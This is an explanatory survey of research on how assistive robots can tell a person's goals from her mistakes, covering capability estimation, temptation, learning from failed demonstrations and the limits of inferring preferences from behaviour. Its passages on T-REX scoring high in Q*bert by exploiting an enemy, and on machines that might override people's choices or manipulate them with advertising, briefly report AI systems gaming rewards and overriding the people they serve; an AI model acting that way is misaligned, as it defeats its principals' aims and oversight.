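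Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, infer a person's capability along with her goal. They define capability as the probability that an action she attempts succeeds, and keep it separate from the physics of the task. The robot counts her successes and failures. If it starts with one of each and then sees her open a jar once in five tries, it estimates her capability at 2/7, or about 0.29. It keeps the counts when she moves on to a new goal.

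A robot needs to estimate what a person is able to do even when interpreting her decision not to try something. Suppose a woman takes a plastic mug from the counter and leaves a china one on the top shelf. Whichever mug she prefers is worth 10 to her and the other 6, and she multiplies each value by her chance of getting the mug. If the robot thinks she can reach the shelf nine times in ten, her choice favours a preference for plastic by about 21 to 1 (with β at 1). If it thinks she can reach the shelf only one time in five, it expects her to take the plastic mug almost certainly, whichever she prefers, so it learns almost nothing from her choice.

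Lee and colleagues had 28 people fill shopping lists with a robot that couldn't see the list. The rules stopped people from picking up bottles of cleaner and the robot from picking up sweets. People could signal that they wanted something they couldn't take. Over the last three of five rounds, teams whose robot modelled capability scored higher on average than the other teams, though the fourth was the only individual round with a significant difference. The robot that modelled capability also taught people about its own limits, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from its understanding of people's limits.

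### A new aim or a tired arm

A person's capability can drop in the middle of a task. If someone wearing a robotic sleeve doesn't lift a cup as high as usual, she may be aiming for a lower shelf or her arm may be tired. *Attribution-Gated Joint Estimation of Intention and Capability for Assist-as-Needed Upper-Limb Robots* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a robot can confuse the two. If it mistakes a new aim for weakness, it gives help she doesn't need. If she is tired and it infers a new aim instead, it changes the path to suit her sagging arm and may withhold support.

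Their remedy is to measure muscle activity as well as movement. If she keeps pushing against the robot's help, that is evidence for a new aim. If the force she produces doesn't match how hard her muscles are working, that is evidence for a change in capability. The controller turns the two into a weight:

w = evidence for a new aim ÷ (evidence for a new aim + evidence for changed capability)

A small constant keeps w near 0.5 when there is little evidence of either kind. A high w mostly changes the path, and a low w mostly changes the estimate of her strength.

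Nine healthy people tried the controller, wearing wrist weights to simulate weakness. With no added weight, w averaged 0.49 at the usual target, 0.57 at a lower one and 0.62 at a higher one. Adding weight at the usual target reduced w to about 0.4. With a heavy weight and a low target together, w was 0.44, so the weight partly hid the change of target, although the controller still moved the path downwards.

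Li and colleagues also report that the arm stayed closer to the controller's path than it did with two simpler controllers, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the controller adjusts the path to the person. In a second test, participants tired their arms by lifting weights. Their estimated capability then fell and assistance rose, as they should, but neither change was statistically significant. The study did not test whether the method works for people whose muscle signals are themselves abnormal, for example after a stroke.

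### Giving in at the donut shop

The walk that ended at the donut shop illustrates a failure in which the person may know all the facts and be perfectly able to act. Evans and colleagues explain it with hyperbolic discounting, in which people value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it:

present value = reward ÷ (1 + k · delay)

k sets how much delay matters. Suppose k is 1, a donut is worth 6 and lunch at the vegetarian café is worth 10. When Alice sets out, the donut shop is four steps away and the café is six. The donut is worth 6/5 = 1.2 to her and the café 10/7, or about 1.4, so she heads for the café. Two steps from the donut shop, both are worth 2. One step away, the donut is worth 3 and the café 2.5, and she goes in for a donut.

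This reversal would not happen if the formula cut the value by the same fraction for every step of delay, because both values would then grow by the same factor as she walked.

Alice is what Evans and colleagues call a naive agent, meaning that she expects to rank the options at the shop door as she ranks them now. Beth discounts in the same way but is sophisticated, meaning that she predicts her own lapse. She knows that the short route ends in a donut, which is worth 1.2 to her at the start. If a seven-step detour reaches the café without passing the shop, lunch by that route is worth 10/8 = 1.25, so she takes it. If the detour takes eight steps, lunch is worth only 1.1, so she heads for the donut from the outset.

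A robot needs several observations to recognise this pattern, preferably of choices made both near the temptation and far from it. It also needs evidence of what the person knows. Alice walked past a nearer donut shop, and some of the people who explained her walk thought she hadn't known it was open. When 120 other people were told that Alice and Beth knew the area, and saw two earlier trips to the café, they rated temptation as the best explanation of both routes.

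In a final experiment, 50 people saw a figure eat at the donut shop twice and take the detour to the café once. Under a model without hyperbolic discounting, the figure prefers donuts and the detour is noise. Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.59 that the figure prefers the café, and 54% of the people agreed. The margin of error was 7 points, so people may have been evenly split, but they clearly didn't just count visits.

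### Is a repeated lapse a mistake?

Evans and colleagues treat it as one. In their model, a person prefers whatever has the higher value before discounting, so Alice prefers the café however often she eats donuts. They give the example of someone who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. An observer who counted cigarettes would predict this person's behaviour well but misjudge what the person values. Repeated behaviour doesn't settle what someone prefers, because a bias can recur as reliably as a preference. Beth's detour is better evidence, since someone who liked donuts more would have no reason to walk further to avoid them.

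The economists' rule that choices reveal preferences leads to the opposing answer. Alice stood at the door with the café a short walk away, nothing stopped her, and she chose the donut. The formula gives her ranking at each moment but doesn't determine which moment counts. Evans and colleagues decided that delay shouldn't count, but someone else could decide that the choice at the door shows her real preference. A resolution may also be insincere, as when an 85-year-old tells her doctor that she will give up biscuits only to be polite.

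Alice made a mistake on either view, because she wrongly predicted what she would do when she reached the donut shop. A robot could warn her about that without judging whether she should eat donuts. If Beth had to walk past the shop and gave in, she would have predicted it correctly. Her preference changes between noon and one o'clock, and data about her behaviour cannot show which preference should count.

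Data can at least show whether a person's wishes conflict. Suppose a woman asks her robot for biscuits every evening, and the robot also helps her write next week's shopping list. If she puts biscuits on the list, she wants them when planning ahead as well as in the moment, and the robot has no reason to treat the evening request as a lapse. If she leaves them off every week and tells the robot not to buy any, her wishes conflict, and the robot can't satisfy them all.

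## Learning from demonstrations that failed

A person can also teach a robot a task by demonstrating it or by guiding the robot's arm through it. This removes some doubt about her goal, because she evidently wants the robot to learn the task. But her demonstration may fail. Suppose a woman with a stiff shoulder shows a robot how to pour a glass of water, but her arm stops short of the glass and the water lands on the table. Most of what she did was right, but she may tell the robot only that the attempt failed.

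Engineers often throw away recordings of failed demonstrations. Grollman and Billard (2012), in *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, point out that anyone who wants a robot to do something they can't do themselves must then learn to do it or pay someone who can. Many people who need a care robot can neither learn the task nor pay someone to demonstrate it.

Some researchers who keep recordings of failed demonstrations, such as a failed pour, treat them as near misses and have the robot try similar movements. Others treat them as examples to avoid, so the robot learns to behave differently.

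### Searching around a near miss

Grollman and Billard (2011), in *Donut as I do*, proposed learning from failed attempts while deliberately avoiding the person's mistakes. In the 2012 version, the robot fits bell curves to the failed attempts, which describe how fast the person moved at each position of the arm. A robot that learns from successes would move at the average speed. After failures, the average is a poor choice, so Grollman and Billard replace each bell curve with a "donut", a distribution with a dip in the middle. It is a wide bell curve minus a narrow one:

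D(x) = γ · N(x; μ, wide) − (γ − 1) · N(x; μ, narrow)

Here x is a speed, N is a bell curve, μ is the average speed in the failed attempts, and γ is 2 in the experiments. Suppose μ is 20 cm per second, and the narrow and wide curves have standard deviations of 2 and 4. The two terms cancel at 20, so the robot won't repeat the average failed speed. The most likely speeds are about 16 and 24, and speeds much further from 20 are unlikely.

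The robot searches further from the average of the person's attempts where those attempts differ more. Where they agree, it stays close to what she did, because Grollman and Billard take agreement as a sign that she was confident. This could go wrong if she has a stiff shoulder and her arm stops at the same place every time. Her attempts would then agree, and the robot would search too close to the movement that failed.

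The robot used the method to learn two tasks that needed only one moving joint, starting from two failed human attempts at each. It took an average of 4.2 attempts to knock a foam block so that it stood on end, without any score for its failed tries. Launching a ball into a basket with a catapult took an average of 6.7 attempts.

When the robot received a score for each attempt, the donut method needed an average of 4.3 attempts for the block and 7.7 for the basket. PoWER, an existing method that averages past attempts according to their scores, needed 4.6 and 11.0. These averages may not differ significantly, but the donut method was much more consistent.

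The approach worked less well when the robot had more settings to vary. In simulated tasks with up to four settings, such as the position of a golf ball and the speed and angle of the shot, Grollman and Billard tried a distribution with a separate hole at each failure. The best method overall had no holes and searched around the person's last attempt. On a hard task, it needed 335 tries with one person's data, while a version with holes needed 6,547. With another person's data, the version with holes did better, needing 59 tries rather than 198. Grollman and Billard concluded that people improve as they practise, and that the robot probably needs further feedback, such as "better" or "worse".

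Failed attempts still indicate roughly which actions a robot should try. In *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems* (Rai, de Chambrier and Billard, 2013), a robot learned ping-pong faster from failed human demonstrations than with a random strategy.

### Steering away from failure

Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, use successful and failed demonstrations together. They extend maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which describes behaviour by its features, such as how often the spout is over the cup. The original method looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that matches the average features of successful demonstrations and is otherwise as random as possible. The extension also rewards the robot for differing from the failures:

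maximise H + Σₖ θₖzₖ − (λ/2)‖θ‖²

subject to μₖ(robot) = μₖ(successes) and zₖ = μₖ(robot) − μₖ(failures)

- H measures how random the robot's choices are.
- μₖ is the average amount of feature k in someone's behaviour.
- zₖ is the difference between the robot and the failures on feature k.
- θₖ sets how much that difference counts, and the method chooses it along with the policy.
- λ keeps the θ values small.

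The robot's reward for each feature is then the sum of two weights. The success weight rises when the robot shows less of the feature than the successful demonstrations do, and falls when it shows more. The failure weight has an exact formula:

failure weight = (μₖ(robot) − μₖ(failures)) / λ

This formula can penalise actions the person wanted. In the pouring example, suppose a carer has also given some successful demonstrations. Both women tilt the jug, but only the carer holds the spout over the cup. An untrained robot does each half the time. The table uses invented figures to show the failure weights when λ is 1.

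| Feature | Successes | Failures | Untrained robot | Its failure weight | Robot that matches successes | Its failure weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilts the jug | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Spout over the cup | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 1 | +1 |

At first the method penalises tilting, even though pouring requires it. But the robot must also match the successes, so the success weight pushes it to tilt more often. As its tilting becomes more like that in the failures, the penalty shrinks to 0. The reward for holding the spout over the cup grows.

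Shiarlis and colleagues also start with a large λ and reduce it gradually. This lets the method find good weights for the successes before the failures have much influence, as Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) explain in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*. If λ started at 0.1 in the example, the initial penalty on tilting would be −5 instead of −0.5.

The protection depends on having successful demonstrations. If we remove the carer's pours and keep λ at 0.1, nothing offsets the penalty, and the robot tilts the jug less than once in 10,000 opportunities. The method can also penalise a harmless feature that appears only in the failures. If the woman always pours into her favourite blue cup and the carer uses a white one, the robot will learn to avoid the blue cup.

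In simulations, a robot had to reach a target without hitting a moving obstacle. The method learned a better policy than the original method did, even when the failures came from an agent that wanted both to reach the target and to hit the obstacle, and so overlapped with the successes. In a simpler scenario, where the failing agent only wanted to hit the obstacle, failures from five starting positions still helped when the successes covered 2,000 starting positions.

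A further test used 47 recordings of an expert driving a telepresence robot (a video screen on wheels) politely towards a person. The 59 failures came from a simulator, where someone deliberately drove the robot into people, made it follow them or stopped it too close to them. The researchers learned one reward from each set, treated these as the true rewards and generated new demonstrations from them. Their method again beat the original.

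We can learn little from these experiments about people who, like the woman with the jug, have the right aim but fail, because the failures came from agents with different aims or from someone misbehaving on purpose.

Later researchers adapted the idea. Xie, Li and Zhang used failures to constrain the possible rewards (*Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues used the learner's own failures, so the robot didn't have to work out what a person meant by them (*Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). Wu and Cao trained a program to measure how much a learner's behaviour differs from past failures, and used that measure as a frequent reward (*On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, 2025).

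### Ranking the attempts

A "failed" label doesn't distinguish a pour that lands 12 cm from the cup from one that lands 3 cm away. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, instead ask for a ranking of the attempts from worst to best. Their method, T-REX, trains a neural network to give higher total rewards to higher-ranked attempts:

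P(B is better than A) = exp(R_B) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

R_A and R_B are the total rewards of the two attempts. This is the noisy-choice formula applied to a pair of recordings. Once the rewards fit the ranking, ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns more reward.

The robot can therefore do better than any attempt it has seen. If the woman's pours land 12, 8 and 3 cm to the left of the cup, ranked from worst to best, the network may learn that closer is better. But it could also learn that further right is always better, which fits the ranking equally well and would make the robot move the jug past the cup. A lower-ranked pour that landed too far right would correct this.

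Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, using demonstrations from partly trained programs. It outscored the best demonstration in seven games and scored more than twice as high in four of those. In the eighth, *Hero*, it scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. In *Q\*bert* it scored about 32,000 against 800, although the learned reward predicted true scores poorly. It did this by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge, so the high score is weak evidence that T-REX had learned the aim of the game. When trained on recordings of novice human players, it outscored the best of them in three of five games.

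T-REX can learn from imperfect rankings. Online workers' comparisons agreed with the true order only 63% to 88% of the time, but T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. It also worked in simulated movement tasks when Brown and colleagues ranked attempts in the order they were made, assuming that a learner improves. This fits Grollman and Billard's finding about the last attempt. But someone who is tiring, or whose illness is progressing, may get worse with each try, and a robot that ranked their attempts this way would rank the worst one highest.

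### Estimating each teacher's skill

When several people teach a robot, some will be better than others. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, need no labels or rankings, only a record of who gave each demonstration. They assume that everyone is trying to do the same task but may be wrong about it in a consistent way:

reward weights of person i = θ + εᵢ

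θ holds the true weights, which everyone shares, and εᵢ is person i's deviation from them. Each person also has their own rationality parameter, βᵢ, for how reliably they pick the better action. The method estimates all of these together, and people with a higher β have more influence on the estimate of θ.

In simulated grid worlds, the method did 30.3% better on average than standard inverse reinforcement learning. In a simulated lunar landing with noisy, biased demonstrators, it scored 1.34 times as much as the best demonstrator, while the method it builds on scored 0.81 times as much. In both tests, the demonstrators were generated by essentially the same kind of model that the method assumes. In two Atari games, where the researchers combined recordings of people with recordings of a skilled program, it did 17% better than the method it builds on.

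The split between θ and ε isn't unique. Suppose Ann behaves as if a tidy table is worth 3 and Ben as if it is worth 1. The true value could be 2, with each off by 1, or 0, with both overrating tidiness. Beliaev and Pedarsani add a penalty for large deviations, which favours 2.

Learning from several people's demonstrations together makes sense if they are trying to do the same job to the same standard, but not if they like different things. A robot that learned this way from everyone in a care home would treat one resident's unusual wish as an error. It would also give more weight to a carer with steady hands than to a resident with a tremor.

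### Goals from videos of accidents

*Learning Goals from Failure* (Epstein and Vondrick, 2020) used videos of failures that people did not intend as demonstrations. The videos came from a collection of 20,338 clips from YouTube "fail" compilations, described in *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video* (2019). The causes of failure include poor planning, poor execution, and limited skill, knowledge or perception. The training labels mark when each action went wrong but do not give the cause.

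Epstein and Vondrick trained a neural network to judge whether each short clip came before, during or after the moment an action started to fail, and whether a sequence of clips was in a sensible order. It classified 77.9% of clips correctly, compared with 64.0% for a network first trained on a large set of mostly successful actions.

The researchers then tested whether the network had learned anything about goals. Online workers had described what each person was trying to do and what went wrong, and the researchers reduced the answers to a subject, a verb and an object. The network's features predicted these words correctly 36.3% of the time on average, against 30.0% for the network trained on successful actions. But a network with random weights scored 30.4%, so the gain was small. The test also combined goals with descriptions of what went wrong, and only the goals concern what the person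 wanted.

The researchers also proposed an "auto-correct" for actions. It changes the network's representation of a failed action just enough to make the action look intentional, then searches for videos that match the result. But the smallest change may not lead to the person's goal. If a man drops a tray on his way to the table, the nearest intentional action might be putting the tray on the floor.

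### Failures as information about the world

Recent work often uses failed attempts to teach a robot how things behave, rather than what a person wants. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes a model that predicts video of what happens after a robot acts. Successful demonstrations contain few examples of things going wrong, and the model's predictions were less realistic for failed actions than for successful ones. Further training, with rewards for following the robot's actions and for physical plausibility, improved both. A robot with such a model could predict that water poured too early will land on the table, but it would still need to know that the person pouring wanted the water in the cup.

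Failed demonstrations can also help a robot practise. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) takes intermediate goals from demonstrations, choosing ones that are difficult but within the robot's current ability. Failed demonstrations can also supply these goals, because a failed attempt may still pass through useful situations. In simulated robot tasks, the method still performed well when 30% or 50% of the demonstrations had failed, while the comparison methods got much worse.

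Goal sampling overcomes some of the donut method's difficulty with complex tasks, since the robot can reuse parts of a failed attempt instead of searching around the whole of it. *Rollback* (2026) suggests why this can work, since it found that a robot's successful and failed ball throws differed mainly in the release. But the goal-sampling experiments created failed demonstrations by adding random noise to an expert's actions, so these failures resemble slips. If a person demonstrates a bad plan or acts on a false belief, the intermediate goals may be wrong.

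## Why behaviour alone cannot separate desire from error

Every method so far has relied on an assumption about how people go wrong, for example that they plan only a few steps ahead or that their hands slip. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a robot needs such assumptions. However long it watches someone, it can't learn from behaviour alone both what the person wants and what mistakes they make.

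### Four explanations of a missed tablet

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two parts, a reward function, R, and a planner, p. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and includes all of the person's skill, biases and lapses. The person's behaviour, π, is what the planner produces from the reward function:

π = p(R)

The robot sees π and has to work out both p and R. This is like trying to find two numbers when you know only that their product is 12. They could be 3 and 4, 2 and 6, or −3 and −4.

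Suppose a man is meant to take a tablet every morning. He takes it when his daughter phones at breakfast and misses it otherwise. At least four combinations of planner and reward fit this behaviour.

- A flawed planner: he wants to take the tablet every day but forgets unless something reminds him, and the phone call does.
- A rational planner: the tablets make him queasy and he would rather not take them, but he likes to be able to tell his daughter truthfully that he has. He does exactly what he wants every day.
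- A perverse planner: he wants to miss every tablet, but his planner works backwards and aims for the opposite of what he wants. On days without a call, he misses the tablet only because he forgets to take it. This is the first explanation with both signs reversed.
- An indifferent planner: he wants nothing at all, and his routine would be the same whatever he wanted.

All four explanations predict the same behaviour every morning, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is always 1. If the robot starts with odds of 3 to 1 that he is forgetful rather than queasy, those odds will be the same after a year of breakfasts. Yet he needs a reminder if he is forgetful, and might need a different tablet or no help at all if he is queasy.

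The same problem arises with any behaviour. For every reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour, if only one that produces it whatever the reward. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever a robot then does, under some possible reward function its choice is at least half as bad as the worst possible choice.

We reject the perverse planner because we assume that people generally act towards what they want, not because the man's behaviour rules it out. Using cues such as retrying to infer what someone wants requires the same assumption, since a perverse planner could also make someone try again.

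### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea by measuring the complexity of a planner and reward function as the length of the shortest computer program that produces them.

1. A program for any pair that fits the man's behaviour also gives the behaviour itself, with one short extra instruction to apply the planner to the reward. So no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour.
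2. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the behaviour. The indifferent planner is one. Another awards the man a point for whatever he actually does and nothing for anything else, and has him always take the action with the most points. Every missed tablet is then exactly what he wanted. These pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits can be.
3. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward adds almost nothing to the program. Any sensible pair therefore has a twin of about the same length with the opposite reward.
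4. The sensible pair is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which of the man's omissions are mistakes and how serious they are.

The first three steps hold for any reasonable programming language, though someone could invent a language in which the true pair has a very short name. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the fourth step but don't prove it. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, with a stronger effect for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's errors would need many details like this. But even if the fourth step is wrong, the third means that a robot can't use simplicity to work out whether the man wants his tablets or wants to avoid them.

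### A perfect record of behaviour

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had reached a similar view in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He wrote that researchers had made very little headway on finding a reasonable account of what a person wants, even assuming unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations.

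More accurate prediction doesn't solve this problem. A robot that predicted the man's breakfasts perfectly and copied him would miss the same tablets. To do better than he does, it needs a model of his mistakes to distinguish the behaviour it should keep from the behaviour it should correct, which is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair". Ordinary machine learning can't find the right error model because it selects models by how well they predict behaviour, and the forgetful man and the queasy man behave identically.

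Christiano doubts that describing all the ways people fall short is any easier than describing human behaviour completely. But he makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, in which people act roughly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. Opening a cabinet is probably such a task. Taking a tablet may not be, even though it looks just as narrow, because the decision may involve side effects, pride and how long someone hopes to live.

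### When the human model is slightly wrong

An engineer has to choose some human model, and it will never be exactly right. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies how much a small error matters. It measures the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order, to 1, where they are opposites. It then examines which errors in the human model still guarantee a small difference between the true and inferred reward functions.

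An error in β, the rationality parameter, does no harm by this standard. It makes all the inferred rewards too large or too small by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already established this. But the theorem assumes that the robot knows exactly how often the person takes each action in every situation. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β can still do a lot of damage when the robot has only a few observations.

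By contrast, the guarantee fails for any error in how much the person values later rewards, however small. The inferred reward function can then differ from the true one by 0.5, which Skalse and Abate describe as very large. For example, suppose a reward function gives the man a bonus of 990 points for entering the kitchen and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving one step later. If he values a reward one step away at 0.99 of an immediate one, the bonus and penalty cancel, because 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0. A robot that assumes 0.99 can't tell whether his reward function includes them, and might include them in the one it infers. But if the true figure is 0.98, they leave a surplus of 10 points for every visit to the kitchen, which could outweigh everything he cares about. Scaling up the bonus and penalty together would increase the surplus.

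The same theorem holds when the person is wrong about what their actions do. For example, a robot could misread the actions of the man with the bed control, who thought each tap raised the bed by 5 degrees.

Small errors in measuring behaviour can also lead to large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose tea is worth 0.01 points more to someone than coffee. At β = 1, the noisy-choice model predicts that she will choose tea 50.25% of the time. If coffee is worth 0.01 points more, the prediction is 49.75%. A robot would need to watch tens of thousands of choices to tell these opposite preferences apart.

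These worst-case results rule out a guarantee, but they don't show that large errors are common. The theorems also allow almost any reward function, including one that gives a huge reward for walking through a door. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the candidate reward functions could avoid some of these problems, as long as the true one is still included. A robot that considers only a few kitchen goals has such a limit, but those goals may not include what the person wants.

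Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) report a pessimistic and an optimistic result in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. The pessimistic one applies to actions on a continuous scale, such as how far to push a joystick. For any set of recorded actions, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the robot's model predicts but whose true reward function is far from the one the robot infers. Hong and colleagues prove this with a hypothetical person who departs from the model at exactly the actions the robot happened to record, a case they consider unlikely in practice.

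Their optimistic result requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, making an option more rewarding must never make a person less inclined to choose it. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Under this condition:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

The human model's error measures how far its predicted probabilities are from the person's real ones. The constant c is larger when the person's choices depend more strongly on the reward. Halving the model's error halves the upper limit on the reward error, so the model is worth improving.

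Simulations of overconfident, short-sighted and inexperienced people fitted this result. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing *Lunar Lander* and trained a program to imitate them. As they changed the robot's human model from a near-perfect player to this imitation, the robot's estimate of where the players wanted to land steadily improved. But the robot had to infer only one number, and the condition fails in some simple navigation problems.

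Hong and colleagues also assumed that only one reward function fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that this is seldom true, and it clearly isn't true of the missed tablets. The optimistic result is therefore a good reason to refine a human model that is already roughly right, but it can't help a robot tell whether forgetfulness or queasiness was the cause.

### Mistaking an ordinary action for a lesson

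A person who knows that a robot is learning from her may act partly to teach it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compare a teaching person with a "literal" one, who simply does what she wants. In their example, a robot needs to learn whether it may walk on some grass. If walking on the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to choose the grass or the pavement, but a teaching person always chooses the grass to show the robot that it is allowed.

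Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is forbidden and sees her take the pavement. If it assumes that she is literal, that probability rises to 2/3. If it assumes that she is teaching, it rises to 1. When she really is teaching, the literal assumption leaves the robot less sure than it should be that the grass is forbidden. The teaching assumption makes the robot wrongly certain that the grass is forbidden when she is literal and the grass is allowed.

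Milli and Dragan prove that when a person and a robot share a goal, mistaking a teaching person for a literal one is never worse than mistaking a literal person for a teaching one. A teaching person adapts to a robot that takes her literally, so the two do at least as well together as that robot would with a literal person. That robot is already the best partner for a literal person, so a robot that treats a literal person as a teacher can't do better.

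Milli and Dragan checked this with data from 60 people who had walked through grids of coloured tiles, some of which took away points. Some of these people knew that a learner would see their route. As predicted, wrongly assuming that people were teaching did more harm than wrongly assuming that they weren't. More surprisingly, the literal assumption that people weren't teaching did slightly better even for those who were trying to teach, though this difference wasn't significant. Milli and Dragan suggest that people vary in how much they teach. But estimating this for each person didn't help the robot, and they found that a model that predicts people better can lead to worse inferences about what they want. So if the man puts his tablet box away while the robot is watching, the robot should hesitate to treat this as a message.

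### Learning the mistakes from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn a person's planner instead of writing one by hand. Because they knew this was impossible without any assumptions, they looked for a small set that would be enough. In both versions of their method, they assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed that the robot knows what the person wants in some of those tasks in the first version, and that the person is close to optimal in the second.

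The method represents the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and predicts the person's actions. In the first version, the network learns from the tasks with known rewards. The method then keeps the network fixed and searches for rewards that explain the person's behaviour in the other tasks. In the second version, the network first learns to imitate a perfect planner. The method then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

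Shah and colleagues tested both versions on 12 kinds of simulated people in grid worlds. Some planned perfectly, while others gave in to temptation, were short-sighted, or were too confident or not confident enough. Each kind came with and without random noise. The table shows the share of the maximum possible reward a robot would collect by acting on the rewards it inferred.

| Method | Average of all 12 | Perfect planner | Perfect planner with noise |
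|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 67% | 87% | 9% |
| Network that assumes noisy choice | 80% | 74% | 91% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| Learned planner, person close to optimal | 86% | 89% | 91% |
| The same, without the near-optimal starting point | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact calculation that assumes near-perfect planning | 72% | 98% | 9% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. But without the near-optimal starting point, the second version failed almost completely, because the data fit the true rewards and their opposites equally well.

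Shah and colleagues were cautious about the gains from learning. A neural network only approximates planning, and the exact calculation beat both learned planners for all six kinds of people whose actions contained no noise. They concluded that the loss from approximation outweighed the gain from learning, although the exact calculation did very badly for some people whose actions were noisy. Each test used 8,000 demonstrations, including 7,000 with known rewards in the first version. A home robot would have far fewer demonstrations and would seldom have confirmation of what the person had wanted.

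### What can break the tie

If people make the same kind of mistake in many tasks, the robot can use the rest of the man's day to learn why he misses his tablets. Suppose he enjoys a radio programme at eleven. If a forgetful man would miss it six days in ten and a man with a good memory one day in ten, each missed programme favours forgetfulness by 6 to 1. But this assumes that he wants to hear the programme and that he forgets tablets in the same way. Shah and colleagues call the assumption of a shared bias strong, because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. He could also be both forgetful and queasy.

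Watching someone perform more tasks doesn't remove the need for assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann note that observing a perfectly rational person in every possible environment would reveal their reward function, apart from its scale. Even this might not be enough if the person makes mistakes.

The robot could also ask the man, though this would interrupt him. But his answer is behaviour too, so the robot has to assume something about how people answer. Suppose he would say yes 90% of the time if he meant to take his tablets, and 50% of the time, out of politeness, if he didn't. If the robot starts from even odds, a yes raises the probability that he means to take them to only 0.64. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

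The robot might learn more from an experiment, such as switching on a small light on the tablet box on mornings when the daughter doesn't phone. He should then take more tablets if he has been forgetting them, but the light should make little difference if he has been avoiding them. This assumes that the light only reminds him. If he starts taking tablets because he feels watched, the robot has changed his behaviour without learning what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the same mistake in systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the sales that people like the products. They also warn that a machine trying to satisfy an inferred reward function may have an incentive to override people's choices.

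Knowledge of human psychology can give the robot a starting probability for each explanation. People often forget tablets or dislike their side effects, but they rarely plan backwards, so the robot can almost ignore the perverse planner. Knowing about a person's bias can also help the robot learn more from their behaviour, as with Chan and colleagues' short-sighted driver.

This kind of knowledge assumes that the man resembles the people psychologists have studied. It also includes the psychologists' judgements about what counts as a mistake. They call it a bias when a social security number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, because they have already decided that the number shouldn't matter.

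A designer might decide that forgetting a tablet is a mistake but avoiding nausea isn't, or that a decision the man made with his doctor counts for more than what he does at breakfast. Armstrong and Mindermann call such judgements normative assumptions and argue that a robot can't do without them. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that facts about what is can't, by themselves, establish what ought to be. They suggest that people share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about each other's mistakes.

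A normative assumption can also concern how someone reaches a decision. In another of their examples, Alice accepts a bet at poker. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that he will win. Her move is the same in both cases, but her reasoning would reveal which she wants. An observer would need further assumptions about what her brain signals mean to read that reasoning from them.

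*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) expresses an assumption about error as a number. For each person who demonstrates a task, someone sets a limit on how far that person falls short of the best possible behaviour. The method then keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits, instead of choosing just one.

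In a simplified version of the tablet example, suppose the man takes four tablets in ten. He falls short by 0.6 if he wants them all, by 0.4 if he wants none, and by 0 if he doesn't care. If the method assumes he can fall short by at most 0.6, all three possibilities remain. A neighbour with the same prescription takes nine in ten, and her limit is 0.2. She would fall short by 0.9 if she wanted none, so the method rules that out for her. It also rules it out for him, but only because it assumes that they want the same thing.

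Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges the set of possible reward functions. With sufficiently varied demonstrators, the set can shrink until the truly best behaviour is best or nearly best under every remaining function, even if nobody demonstrated anything close to it. But the set always includes indifference, because any behaviour is consistent with having no goal, and the method needs extra rules to handle this. Kim and colleagues tested the method in grid worlds and on language models, but not on people who need care.

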